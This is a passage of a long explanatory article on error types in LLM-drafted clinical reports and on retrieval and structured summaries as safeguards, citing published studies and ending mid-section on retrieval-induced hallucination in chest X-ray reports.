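# Retrieval and structured summaries as safeguards against missing context and factual error in AI-written clinical reports

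## Machine-written clinical reports and the errors they make

A clinical report condenses what clinicians have recorded about a patient into a document that someone else will act on. Large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, now draft many of these reports, and clinicians check and correct the drafts instead of writing the reports themselves. The drafts read well, but some contain statements that the patient's record doesn't support, and many leave out important information. Researchers and vendors widely propose two safeguards. One is to search for the relevant source text and give it to the model to write from. The other is to condense the record into a structured summary and write the report from that. How much either safeguard can help depends on the kind of error.

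### The documents and how a model drafts them

A discharge summary informs the clinicians who take over after a hospital stay about the diagnoses, test results, treatment and follow-up. Templates cover much of it, but someone has to write the brief hospital course, a narrative of what happened between admission and discharge. About 80% of the electronic record is free text, according to *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, and clinicians search it by hand.

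A chart summary is for a doctor who is about to see a patient and has no time to read years of notes. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) lists three tools that write such summaries: one built into Epic's record software, Stanford's ChatEHR and Penn Medicine's Chart Hero. *CARE* (2026), a paper on flagging errors in medical summaries, notes that models can also write the impression section of a radiology report, which draws the conclusion, from the findings section, which describes the image. Much of the research on errors concerns visit notes that a model writes from the transcript of a consultation.

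The source record for such a report consists of the notes, test results, medication lists, images and earlier reports behind it. In the simplest arrangement, software collects the notes as text, adds an instruction (the prompt) and sends both to the model. The model then produces the report one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each a likely continuation of everything before it. Which tokens are likely depends partly on the notes and partly on the huge body of text the developer used to train the model, and nothing in the procedure marks which of the two a phrase came from. For example, advice to come back if the fever returns is a likely ending for an emergency summary, even if nobody gave that advice. Models can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, called the context window, so part of a record that exceeds this limit is left out.

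### Four kinds of error

Mrs Hale, an invented patient, is 74 and spends five days in hospital with pneumonia. Her chest scan also shows a small lung nodule, and the radiologist advises a repeat scan in three months. On the third day her kidney tests worsen and the doctors stop ramipril, a blood pressure drug. Two weeks earlier, a clinic in another town had started her on apixaban, a blood thinner. The clinic's letter never reached the hospital's system, and Mrs Hale, who was feverish, did not mention the drug. An AI model drafts her discharge summary from the hospital's notes.

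The draft includes a cardiology appointment in two weeks, which no note mentions. This is a hallucination, a statement that nothing in the source record supports. The draft also lists ramipril among the medicines to continue, although the record shows it was stopped. This is an inaccuracy, a statement that contradicts the record. Both are unsupported statements. The draft leaves out the nodule, which is an omission because the nodule is clinically important and the record contains it. Apixaban is also absent, but because of missing context, which is information the report needs that never reached the model. This happens when nobody recorded the information, the system had no access to it, or the software did not select it.

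The distinction between hallucination and inaccuracy used here follows Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), who base it on whether the source contains the correct value in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* makes nearly the same distinction but uses the terms "unsupported assertion" and "contradiction". In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) call any misleading medical content a hallucination, regardless of what the patient's record contains, so their figures are a poor guide to report drafting.

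Omission and missing context are easy to confuse because both leave information out of the report. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case of each from a trial of Epic's chart-summary tool at UC San Diego Health. One doctor complained that the summary left out a patient's kidney transplant work-up, which was in one of the notes the tool had summarized. This was an omission, and a more reliable model might have avoided it. Another doctor found that the tool's limit of 8,192 tokens had restricted the summary to two notes. Whatever the remaining notes held was missing context, which a more reliable model would still have lacked.

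The distinction also determines what a test can detect. Williams and colleagues gave the model one note by an emergency physician and graded the summary against that note. The summary could therefore omit a specialist's advice recorded in a different note and still count as free of error.

### Agreement with the record and truth about the patient

A report is faithful if it agrees with the patient's record, and factually accurate if it agrees with what is true of the patient. Suppose someone entered type 2 diabetes in Mrs Hale's problem list by mistake years ago, and later notes carried the entry forward. A draft that lists diabetes is faithful but inaccurate. If a nurse told Mrs Hale to come back if the fever returned, but did not record this advice, a draft that includes it is accurate but unfaithful.

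In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) studied information that models add to news summaries from outside the article. In one example, a model correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article didn't give the year. They argued that such additions are acceptable when they are true and improve the summary. But across summaries of 500 BBC articles, they found that more than 90% of the added material was wrong.

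Clinical researchers disagree about how far to extend that tolerance. The annotation rules in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) let a summary for patients include "Please take your medications as prescribed" even if the hospital course contains no such instruction, because it counts as general medical advice. Williams and colleagues counted comparable sentences as hallucinations. The stricter rule seems right for a discharge summary, because a later doctor may read "we advised her to return if feverish" as a record that the advice was given. The looser rule does little harm in a leaflet for patients.

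Almost every error rate in this field measures whether a report is faithful to the record, because reviewers can rarely check it against the patient. A system could score perfectly and still report that a patient has diabetes when she doesn't, if the record contains that error. When two notes in the record contradict each other, a report can't be faithful to both.

### Error rates without either safeguard

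The largest sentence-by-sentence count comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). The researchers were all employees of Tortus AI, and the first prompts they tested came from the company's own product. They had the June 2023 version of GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of mock primary-care consultations. They tried 18 set-ups on 25 transcripts each, and 50 doctors marked the resulting 450 notes. Of 12,999 note sentences, 191 (1.47%) were hallucinations, and 84 of these (44%) were major, meaning that they could change the diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. Of 49,590 transcript sentences, 1,712 (3.45%) held relevant content that the note lacked, and 286 of these omissions (16.7%) were major.

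Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are a more likely cause of harm than omissions, because a larger share of hallucinations are major. But there were more major omissions (286) than major hallucinations (84). Their averages also combine results from good and bad set-ups. With the same model, major omissions across 25 notes fell from 24 with one prompt to 10 with another.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-4 summarize the physician's note from each of 100 real adult emergency visits at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and instructed it to add nothing that was not in the note. The notes were typically about 800 words long and the summaries about 235. Reviewers found hallucinations in 42% of the summaries, omissions in 47% and inaccuracies in 10%. None of these errors appeared in 33% of the GPT-4 summaries, compared with 10% of those by the older GPT-3.5-turbo.

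The kinds of error behind the 42% matter more than the figure itself. Of the 48 hallucinations that the reviewers categorized, 15 were guesses at words that the hospital had blacked out to protect privacy. Many of the others were follow-up appointments, or standard advice that often suited the patient. Without the redaction and follow-up errors, the error-free share rises to 47%. The guesses are more than an artefact of the test, because a blacked-out word is a clear case of missing context, and the model filled the gap without any sign that it had done so. The most dangerous error in the sample was one of these guesses, which gave a likely stroke as the cause of a patient's vertigo when the diagnosis was migraine.

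Doctors make these errors too. Asgari and colleagues also had clinicians write notes from consultation transcripts, and found slightly more hallucinations in them than in the model's notes, but fewer omissions. The emergency study had no such benchmark. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), also led by Williams, compares a model with physicians on 100 UCSF hospital stays of three to six days. For each stay, GPT-4 Turbo wrote a discharge narrative from the full set of notes, and 22 attending physicians judged it beside the physician's own narrative without knowing which was which. They rated overall quality about the same, at 3.67 out of 5 for the model and 3.77 for the physicians, and had no clear preference. The model's narratives were more concise and less comprehensive.

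The model's discharge narratives contained more errors than the physicians', averaging 2.91 each against 1.82. Omissions made up most of the gap (1.75 against 0.86), and inaccuracies contributed less (0.93 against 0.65). Hallucinations did not contribute, averaging 0.23 per narrative for the model and 0.31 for the physicians. Some of the physicians' "hallucinations" may have been true, since a doctor writing at discharge can know things that nobody charted. The average error was about equally harmful from either author. Because the model made more errors, reviewers rated the potential harm of its whole narratives higher, though both scores were low, at 0.84 against 0.36 on a scale that runs to 7.

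These results come from 2023 and 2024 models, but newer models show the same pattern. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp write senior doctors' ward-round records for 256 poisoning patients at a Chinese hospital. GPT-5.1 made 2.31 errors per record, DeepSeek 2.56 and the physicians 1.38. Omissions again accounted for most of the difference, and invented content was about equally common from all three. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports a similar result from a Dutch hospital, where blinded clinicians rated a built-in tool's summaries as correct as physicians' but less complete. Lin and colleagues had two clinicians examine suspected omissions in Gemini 2.5 Pro's drafts for 25 admissions. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.64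 omissions per draft, but both confirmed only 2.84, so what counts as an omission is partly a matter of opinion.

### Why the rates do not line up

The two studies may describe drafts of fairly similar quality, even though one reports 1.47% and the other 42%. The first figure is a share of sentences and the second a share of summaries, each of which has many sentences that could contain an error. The notes that Asgari and colleagues studied average 29 sentences. If each sentence independently had a 1.47% chance of being a hallucination, the chance that a note contained at least one would be 1 − 0.9853²⁹, or about 35%. Hallucinations probably cluster in awkward consultations, which would lower that figure. The highest possible share is 42%, which would require all 191 hallucinations to fall in different notes.

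The omission rates are also misleading because *CARE* presents 3–4% and 47% as the two ends of one range, even though the 3.45% is a share of transcript sentences. Each consultation has about 110 of these, so the rate amounts to 3.8 omitted sentences per note. The study with the "low" rate found more omissions per document than the one with the "high" rate, although several transcript sentences can carry a single fact.

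Dividing each study's error counts by its number of documents gives a rough common unit.

| Study | Model | Documents | Hallucinations per document | Inaccuracies per document | Omissions per document |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asgari and colleagues | GPT-4 | 450 consultation notes | 0.42, including inaccuracies | not separate | 3.80 |
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-4 | 100 emergency summaries | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
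| *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* | GPT-4 Turbo | 100 discharge narratives | 0.23 | 0.93 | 1.75 |
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | 256 ward-round records | 0.24 | 0.62 | 1.45 |

Omissions outnumber hallucinations in every row of the table. The table supports few other conclusions, since the tasks and reviewers differ. The reviewing standard alone can change the results greatly. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to check notes from three commercial scribes, programs that write up recorded consultations. When the reviewing model and the evidence were kept fixed and only the model's instruction changed, from strict to lenient, the share of suspected errors it upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a failure. A rate from one study is therefore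 a poor baseline for a safeguard tested in another. A useful comparison has the same reviewers grade drafts with and without the safeguard.

### The two safeguards

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a search step before the model writes. Software divides a collection of text into passages, ranks them by relevance to the report and gives the model the highest-ranked ones. In top-K retrieval, the model receives a fixed number of passages, K. The collection may be the patient's own record, other patients' reports or medical reference works. When the record is too long for the model, retrieval can in principle prevent missing context by finding a relevant old note. It can also reduce unsupported statements, for example by supplying the order to stop ramipril so that the model is less likely to guess. Shorter input may make omissions rarer, because there is less text around the nodule.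 Retrieval cannot find the apixaban letter if the software does not search the system that holds it, and it causes missing context when an important passage ranks below the cut-off. The review *Large language models in healthcare* found that RAG was the remedy researchers proposed most often, and warned that it brings new failures when the sources are incomplete, outdated or irrelevant.

With a structured intermediate summary, a model or rule-based program first reduces the record to set fields, a timeline, a problem list or a graph, and the report-writing model works from the result. This mainly guards against omission, because a field for findings that need follow-up forces a search for things like the nodule. A single dated entry showing that ramipril was stopped on day three helps prevent inaccuracy about the drug, and an appointments field marked "none recorded" makes the model less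 likely to invent a cardiology visit. The summary does little about missing context except make the gap visible. The risk is that the report-writing model cannot recover information that the first step drops or garbles.

Two early attempts to write clinical text in stages introduced errors. In one of their 18 set-ups, Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 extract a list of facts from the transcript before it wrote the note. Compared with a structured prompt that had no such step, major hallucinations over 25 notes rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47. At NYU Langone Health, an Epic tool used GPT-3.5 to summarize each note, then GPT-4 to merge those summaries into daily ones and draft the hospital course. It worked in stages to get around short context windows. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and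 colleagues, 2025) reports that summarizing summaries frequently put events in the wrong order.

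## Selecting and retrieving from the patient's own record

Patient charts have grown quickly. Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024), in *Call me Dr Ishmael*, counted the notes already on file when adults arrived at two emergency departments in Wisconsin. The median patient had 5 notes in 2006, when the health system introduced its electronic record, and 359 notes totaling 58,662 words in 2022. Almost one chart in five was longer than *Moby-Dick*. Some charts would fit whole into a current model's context window, but the hospital pays for every token and the model may still miss information, so many systems first select part of the record.

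Retrieval selects from the patient's record in several steps, and a fact lost at any step becomes missing context. There is less research on retrieving from the patient's own chart than the popularity of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) suggests. *Retrieval augmented generation for large language models in healthcare* (Amugongo, Mascheroni and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 70 studies, whose main data sources were the web, the article database PubMed and the medical vocabulary UMLS.

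### What the software can reach

Before any search, someone decides which data stores and dates it will cover. In *Is artificial intelligence capable of generating hospital discharge summaries from inpatient records?*, Ando, Okumura and colleagues (2022) traced the contents of discharge summaries from five Japanese hospitals back to their sources. They found that 39% of the information came from outside the notes of the hospital stay. Of that 39%, 43% came from the patient's earlier records, 18% from referral documents and 11% from no document, so perhaps from the doctor's memory or reasoning. A system that searches only the current stay can therefore find about 61% of what the doctor wrote. Adding earlier records and referral documents would raise this to about 85%, while about 4% of the content has no written source.

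*Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) describes a similar gap. Models' drafts contain about as many facts supported by the earlier record as doctors' summaries do, but the doctors' summaries also contain far more facts that the record doesn't explicitly support.

Even within one hospital, "the notes" may leave out parts of the patient's record. The notes that Patterson and colleagues counted do not include radiology or laboratory reports, because the hospital's software files those as procedures or results. A search of the same notes would find Mrs Hale's lung nodule only if a doctor had mentioned it in one. The searched copy may also be out of date. Stanford's ChatEHR first drew on a database that the hospital updated only nightly, before its developers switched to near-real-time access, according to Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform*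 (2025). With a nightly copy, a draft written on the afternoon that doctors stopped ramipril would still list it as a current drug.

### Splitting notes into passages

Software next cuts each note into passages, often called chunks. Long passages keep a statement with its context but bring in irrelevant text, while short ones are easier to match precisely but may lose that context. Suppose a note lists ramipril and other drugs under the heading "Stopped this admission". If the cut falls between the heading and the list, a model could easily read the list as current medicines.

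*Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (2026) describes two remedies. One is to overlap neighbouring passages, so that a sentence near a cut appears in both. The other is to search small passages but give the model the larger passage around each match. A third remedy, used in *CLI-RAG* (Keerthana and Gupta, 2025), is to split notes first at section headings such as "Assessment" and only then by length, and to label every passage with its note type, section, visit date and position.

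Clean-up rules can remove facts before any search begins. Ali, Strachan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Biomedical Reranking for LLM-Based Question Answering over Longitudinal Clinical Notes*, built a search over the charts of 200 patients who had had weight-loss surgery. They kept notes of up to 2,200 characters whole, cut longer ones into passages of roughly 1,600 characters, and dropped notes shorter than 250 characters as fragments. Dropping short notes removes a lot of clutter, but a note such as "Ramipril held, creatinine up, recheck Thursday" is under 50 characters and could be the only record of the decision. They also removed 7,925 duplicate passages, which frees space for other text, but the surviving copy may have the wrong date for the report.

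### Searching by meaning and by words

For a search by meaning, an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Its training gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The software converts the query in the same way and ranks passages by cosine similarity:

cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

Here A is the query's vector and B is the passage's. The value is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A query about worsening kidney function can therefore retrieve a passage about rising creatinine, even if the two share no words. But "start ramipril" and "stop ramipril" may also get similar vectors because they share a topic, and a discharge summary must reflect whichever came last.

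Keyword search looks for passages that share words with the query. The usual method, BM25, gives more weight to rare words and less to each repetition of a word, and it adjusts for passage length. It works well for drug names but handles synonyms poorly, so a search for "ramipril" would miss a note that says "ACE inhibitor held".

The choice of embedding model makes a large difference. *DR.EHR* (2025) presents models trained for health records. On a test of finding relevant passages within one patient's notes, the smaller model, with 110 million parameters, raised the best mean average precision from 80.21 to 89.12 and beat general-purpose models with 7 billion parameters. This metric rewards ranking all the relevant passages near the top. But each query had only 16.6 passages to rank on average, and a real chart may have hundreds or thousands.

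Many systems run both searches and merge the results. Ali and colleagues take the top 30 passages from each and score every passage by its ranks:

score = 0.30 / (60 + vector rank) + 0.70 / (60 + keyword rank)

A passage scores nothing from a search that doesn't return it. If keyword search ranks a passage first and vector search doesn't find it, the passage scores 0.70/61, or 0.0115. A passage that both searches rank tenth scores 1/70, or 0.0143, and so ranks higher. The formula favours passages that both searches return, which usually improves retrieval but worsens it when the needed passage uses an exact drug name in an otherwise unrelated note.

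### Reranking and the cut-off

Vector search is fast because the software prepares every passage's vector before any query is made. A reranker is slower but more thorough. It processes the query and one passage together to score how well they match, so developers apply it only to a shortlist. Ali and colleagues tested one on 1,000 questions, each with a known source passage, and kept the top ten passages for each. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote the answers.

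| Method | Source passage in the top ten | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No retrieval | not applicable | 6% |
| Vector search | 37.9% | not tested |
| Keyword search | 43.7% | not tested |
| Both combined | 46.6% | 44.8% |
| Both combined, then reranked | 60.6% | 48.6% |

Reranking improved retrieval by 14 percentage points but correct answers by only 3.8. The failures happened at different stages. For 222 questions, the source passage was not on the shortlist, so reranking could not have helped. For another 172, it was on the shortlist but ranked below tenth. The model received the passage for the remaining 606 questions but answered 222 of them wrongly. About a quarter of the answers were correct even without the source passage, probably in part because other notes repeated the same fact.

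These figures are better for comparing the stages than for predicting how well a current system would do. Qwen3-8B both wrote and graded the answers, no human validated the questions, and Ali and colleagues chose their settings on the same 200 patients.

The cut-off K can be very low. *Dual-stage and Lightweight Patient Chart Summarization for Emergency Physicians* (2025) describes a system that passes on only the five sections ranked most relevant to the patient's complaint. If Mrs Hale came back with chest pain, passages about her pneumonia and her scan could fill all five places and leave out the kidney injury that led doctors to stop her ramipril. A larger K makes this less likely, but it gives the model more text to process and mixes the important passages with less relevant ones. Any fixed K also allows the same number of passages for a patient with two active problems as for one with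 twelve.

### Placing the passages in the prompt

Finally, the software arranges the chosen passages in the prompt. Ali and colleagues put the best match first, which suits a question with one answer but scrambles the order of events for a narrative of a hospital stay. The passage in which a doctor stops ramipril may come before the admission medication list that includes it, and without dates the prompt doesn't show which is later. The report would then be inaccurate even though retrieval had found both passages.

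Keerthana and Gupta instead sort the passages by note type, section and position, and put a label with these details before each one. The labels also let a reviewer trace a sentence in the report to its source. The prompt usually includes an instruction to use only the material supplied. Ali and colleagues also instructed their model to return "Insufficient information" when the passages didn't support an answer, which is a simple form of abstention.

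### The most recent notes, up to a limit

Many systems skip most of these steps and take the newest notes until they reach the input limit. Epic's outpatient chart summarizer does this by default, though clinicians can instead select notes by hand. Either way, the tool reads at most 24,000 English characters or 30 notes. Tundra Space's *An Evaluation of Epic EHR AI Outpatient Chart Summarization* (2026) reproduces the ClinicalTrials.gov entry for a randomized trial of the tool that UCLA registered in 2026.

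Thirty notes would fit into 24,000 characters only if they averaged 800 characters or fewer. Bartelt, Joyce and colleagues (2023), in *Two Years After Coding Changes Sought to Decrease Documentation, Notes Remain ‘Bloated’*, measured 1.7 billion American outpatient notes and found an average of 5,002 characters in April 2023. At that length, the tool has room for just under five notes. Notes by trainee doctors are longer. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* gives a median of 10,690 characters for those in its sample, so two would nearly fill the allowance, and half of their text was copied. At about four characters per token, 24,000 characters is about 6,000 tokens. The median emergency patient in Wisconsin had 98,308 tokens of notes in 2022, about sixteen times as much.

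Suppose Mrs Hale sees her own doctor three months after leaving hospital. Since her discharge, two phone calls, a nurse visit, a physiotherapy assessment and a kidney clinic letter have each added a note of average length to her chart. Those five notes use up the allowance. The discharge summary with the advice about the nodule is the sixth most recent note, so the chart summary is missing the context about the nodule just as the repeat scan falls due. The doctor could select the discharge summary by hand, but would need some reason to think it relevant.

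The UCLA trial is unlikely to show how often this happens. It enrolled 284 clinicians, and its primary aim, according to UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*, is to measure the effect on their reported task load. The exploratory outcomes include time, usability and patient experience.

### Filters, searches and database queries

Filtering by note type and date avoids the problem of recent but unimportant notes. A rule such as "all radiology reports from this stay" would find the nodule however the radiologist worded it, and anyone can check what the rule includes. But it would miss a report filed under the wrong type, or an important scan done a week before the date range starts. Patterson and colleagues warn that filters risk missing critical information.

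Database queries work similarly on coded entries. A query for every drug order that ended during the stay returns all of them, including ramipril, without ranking them or cutting the list off at K. But it can only return what staff entered in the coded fields. If a doctor told Mrs Hale to stop a drug and wrote this only in a note, the query would miss it.

Vector search can reach old free text that nobody thought to write a rule for. The best comparison of it with other rules comes from Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*. Their test, BRIE, has 508 questions about 68 Stanford patients with a median of 400 notes each. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the questions and reference answers from the notes, and physicians checked them. Nine models then answered from one of several selections:

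- the newest notes, up to the model's own limit or up to 180,000 tokens
- the top 50 passages by keyword search
- the top 50 passages by vector search

Two Claude models also worked as agents, which searched the chart by keyword, opened notes and decided for themselves when to stop.

The main measure was fact recall, the share of facts in the reference answer that the model's answer also contained. It ranged from 0.28 to 0.78, so even the best combination, Claude Opus 4.7 reading the newest notes, left out more than a fifth of the facts. Across models, vector search did as well as the newest notes or better while using 69% fewer tokens. The gain was largest for a cheap model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose recall rose by 0.18. Keyword search gave mixed results. The agents had lower recall than the same models reading the newest notes, by 0.08 for Opus and 0.04 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

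Vector search performed better than keyword search in the test by Cahoon and colleagues but worse in the test by Ali and colleagues. The embedding models may explain much of the difference. Cahoon and colleagues used a recent model with 8 billion parameters, chosen for its results on healthcare searches, while Ali and colleagues used an older and much smaller one. The questions and patients also differed, so neither result justifies a general rule.

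Some failures in BRIE came from missing context. GPT-5.4 could not describe the plan for a patient's first episode of atrial fibrillation because the old note was outside its window. When an answer depended on a fact more than 180,000 tokens back, average recall fell by 0.16 with the newest notes and by 0.25 with the 180,000-token version, but did not fall significantly with the search methods.

Other failures were omissions. For a patient with a cough and breathlessness, Opus overlooked a 2019 lung function test showing severe obstruction, although the test was in the text it had received. Opus found the test when vector search left out much of the repetitive text around it.

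Searching helped less when the evidence was spread across several encounters. Recall for these questions was lower under every rule, by 0.12 with the newest notes, 0.13 with vector search and 0.20 with the agents. This matters because a report nearly always needs evidence from several places.

### Why a report is harder to retrieve for than a question

A question such as "When was her last bone marrow biopsy?" contains the words and meaning that a search needs, but the instruction "Write the discharge summary" contains almost nothing to match. The instruction's vector is probably close to passages about discharge planning and far from a sentence about a nodule that the summary should mention. The software needs a list of the facts that belong in the report, but nobody has made one, because working out which facts matter for this patient is a large part of writing the report.

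Doctors might not agree on the list either. Cahoon and colleagues looked for other reasonable readings of 100 of their questions and found at least one for 87, each with its own correct answer. When they scored each response against the valid answer it matched best, fact recall rose by 0.12. A whole report leaves much more room for interpretation than a single question.

The more facts a report needs, the more likely retrieval is to miss at least one. Suppose a report needs ten facts, and retrieval finds each with probability 0.9, independently of the others. It finds all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so most reports would be incomplete even though retrieval finds most individual facts. If it finds each fact with probability 0.98, the figure rises to 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. To find all ten facts in nine reports out of ten, retrieval must find each with a probability of about 0.99.

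Real facts are not retrieved independently, so the 35% could be too high or too low. If all ten facts are in the same passage, they are retrieved or missed together, and the report has all ten 90% of the time. If each fact is in its own passage and only nine of the ten passages are retrieved, with the missing one chosen at random each time, every fact still has a 90% chance of being retrieved, but no report is ever complete. In both cases, as with independent retrieval, the average report lacks one fact, so average recall can't be used to distinguish them.

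The calculation also assumes that every fact is equally easy to find, but a single line in an old scan report is easier to miss than a diagnosis that appears in forty notes. If nine facts each have a 0.99 probability of being found and the tenth has only 0.09, the average is still 0.9, but all ten are found in just 8% of cases. The fact most likely to be missed may well be the nodule, which the next doctor is least likely to know about already.

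### CLI-RAG and MediGRAF

A general list written in advance can replace the missing one. Keerthana and Gupta's system, CLI-RAG, takes this approach for progress notes, in which doctors regularly record a patient's state and plan. Only 8.56% of visits in MIMIC-III, a public set of American hospital records, have a progress note, so the system tries to reconstruct the note from 15 other types of document.

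The system searches the record twice. The first search runs preset questions, such as "What procedures were performed?", against all the documents from the visit. It combines keyword and vector scores, removes near-duplicates and records which note types supplied useful passages. The second search covers each of those note types using questions written for that type, such as whether a blood gas result was reported. The model then writes the note from the sorted passages and, for visits after the first, a summary of the previous visit.

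Searching with many narrow questions should retrieve facts from documents that a single broad query would rank too low. But the system can look only for what its designers thought to ask about. Its first search also ranks passages with symptom words higher. This helps with a note about how the patient feels today, but it makes a finding like Mrs Hale's nodule, which causes no symptoms, harder to retrieve.

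Keerthana and Gupta tested CLI-RAG on 1,108 visits by 56 patients, with the open models LLaMA-3 70B and Mistral-7B. In their main result, LLaMA's notes scored 0.877 for temporal consistency, against 0.807 for the real notes. They write that both models beat the real notes on this measure, but in their own figures Mistral's notes scored lower, at 0.825 against 0.913. The score for the real notes also changes with the model under test, which is puzzling.

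The measure is the cosine similarity between a patient's consecutive notes, which is a poor test of accuracy because a note copied unchanged from the previous visit would score a perfect 1. Giving the model a summary of that visit probably raises the score as well. In a separate comparison of structure, fluency and completeness, Mistral-7B chose LLaMA's notes over the clinicians' in 96% of cases. No clinician checked the notes for errors, and the method was not compared with a simpler search. CLI-RAG is a sensible design for scattered records, but there is no good evidence yet that its notes are more accurate or leave out less.

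*Unlocking Electronic Health Records* (Thio, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) describes MediGRAF, a system that combines database queries with text search. Its graph holds the records of ten patients from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the same collection. Each admission, diagnosis, drug, procedure and test result is a node, and links join a patient to admissions and each admission to what happened during it. GPT-4o-mini translates the user's question into a query that follows those links, while a vector search looks through 25 discharge summaries and 64 radiology reports. GPT-4o uses both sets of results to write the answer.

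The graph query alone correctly answered 80% of 100 simple questions, such as a date of birth or the number of admissions, and 51.6% of 31 harder questions that involved several links or a sequence of events. The combined system scored 100% on both sets, but it wrote free text that could contain additional material, whereas a graph query had to return exactly the correct set of records. Thio and colleagues could not calculate the combined system's precision. Part of the improvement may come from this easier standard, since it isn't obvious how searching discharge summaries would correct a wrong count of admissions.

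Two physicians also rated ten answers to complex questions, including requests for summaries. They gave average accuracy scores of 4.4 and 4.9 out of 5 and marked none of the answers as unsafe. However, even if 26% of such answers were unsafe, a sample of ten would contain no unsafe ones about 5% of the time. Both physicians found the answers wordy, and one complained that some text was copied from the notes rather than summarized. Merging the graph results and passages into one block of text made it harder to trace a statement to its source.

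The design suits reports in one respect, since a fixed set of graph queries could fetch every drug change and abnormal result without depending on a ranking. But Thio and colleagues tested it on answering questions, and its text search relied partly on finished discharge summaries, in which a doctor had already picked out what mattered. Software drafting the discharge summary for the current stay doesn't have that document to search.

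## Retrieving other patients' reports and medical reference texts

Retrieval can also bring in text from outside the patient's record. Some radiology systems search other patients' images for ones that look like the new image, then give the model the reports written about them. Other systems retrieve guidelines, textbooks or research papers as background knowledge.

Another patient's report shows how radiologists word a finding and in what order they describe the chest. A guideline can supply facts that the model never learned or has confused. But neither is evidence about this patient. Suppose a guideline recommends a repeat scan after six to twelve months for nodules like Mrs Hale's, but the radiologist who read her scan advised three months. A discharge summary that gave the guideline's interval would be inaccurate, even though the guideline is sound. If the radiologist had given no interval,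 including the guideline's figure without naming its source would be a hallucination, because a later doctor would take it for the radiologist's advice.

### Other patients' findings in a chest X-ray report

Software finds similar cases by comparing the new X-ray's vector with those of past X-rays, then adds the reports of the closest matches to the prompt. This works only if similar-looking X-rays have similar reports. Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Hurts*, tested what happens when the reports differ.

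Idoko and colleagues took 100 studies from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays with the radiologists' reports. LLaVA-1.5, a general-purpose model that accepts images, wrote three reports for each study. For one it received only the image, and for another it also received the reports of the three most similar images in a pool of 400 studies from other patients. For the third, the researchers deliberately supplied three reports that shared no abnormal finding with the patient's own. A labelling program, CheXbert, then recorded which of 14 categories, such as pleural effusion or lung lesion, each report described as present.

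| Measure | Image only | Similar reports | Mismatched reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical F1 | 0.201 | 0.402 | 0.043 |
| Reports with an unsupported finding | 32% | 80% | 98% |
| Reports with an unsupported finding that is also in a retrieved report | 0% | 76% | 98% |
| Reports sharing any finding with a retrieved report | 0% | 91% | 100% |

Clinical F1 measures agreement with the radiologist's report. It combines precision (P), the share of the generated report's findings that the radiologist also reported, with recall (R), the share of the radiologist's findings that the generated report contains:

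F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Retrieving similar reports doubled the model's F1 score. In 55 of the 100 studies, the retrieved reports led the model to include a true finding that it had missed from the image alone. But they also raised the share of reports with an unsupported finding from 32% to 80%. F1 still rose because the image-only reports contained so few correct findings that even a mixture of right and wrong additions improved the score. A developer who looked only at F1 would have missed the increase in unsupported findings.

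The third row of the table shows what Idoko and colleagues call retrieval-induced hallucination, a finding that is in the generated report and at least one retrieved report but not in the radiologist's. Some matches will be coincidences, since three full reports mention many findings. To estimate how many, they checked the image-only reports for matches too. Of these, 18% had an unsupported finding that was also in a report that retrieval would have supplied, far below the 76% and 98% with retrieval.

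The 18% is probably too low an estimate of chance matches, because the image-only reports had fewer unsupported findings that could match. Only 32 of them had any, and 18 of those (56%) matched by coincidence. If the same proportion held for the 80 faulty reports written with similar cases, about 45 would match by coincidence, still far fewer than the 76 that did match.

The wording of the reports is stronger evidence of copying. With similar reports in the prompt, 95% of the generated reports contained a run of at least eight words that was in a retrieved report but not in the radiologist's. With mismatched reports the figure was 100%, and with the image alone it was zero. The longest copied run in a report had a median length of 17 words and reached 70 in one case. (The 91% in the table measures something else, since it counts any shared finding, whether true or false and however worded.)

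Much of the copied text was specific to the other patient, including the position of a catheter, a large goitre "as seen on prior CT" and an absent right breast. A doctor who read about the absent breast would reasonably assume the patient had had a mastectomy.

### Why similar images bring the wrong reports

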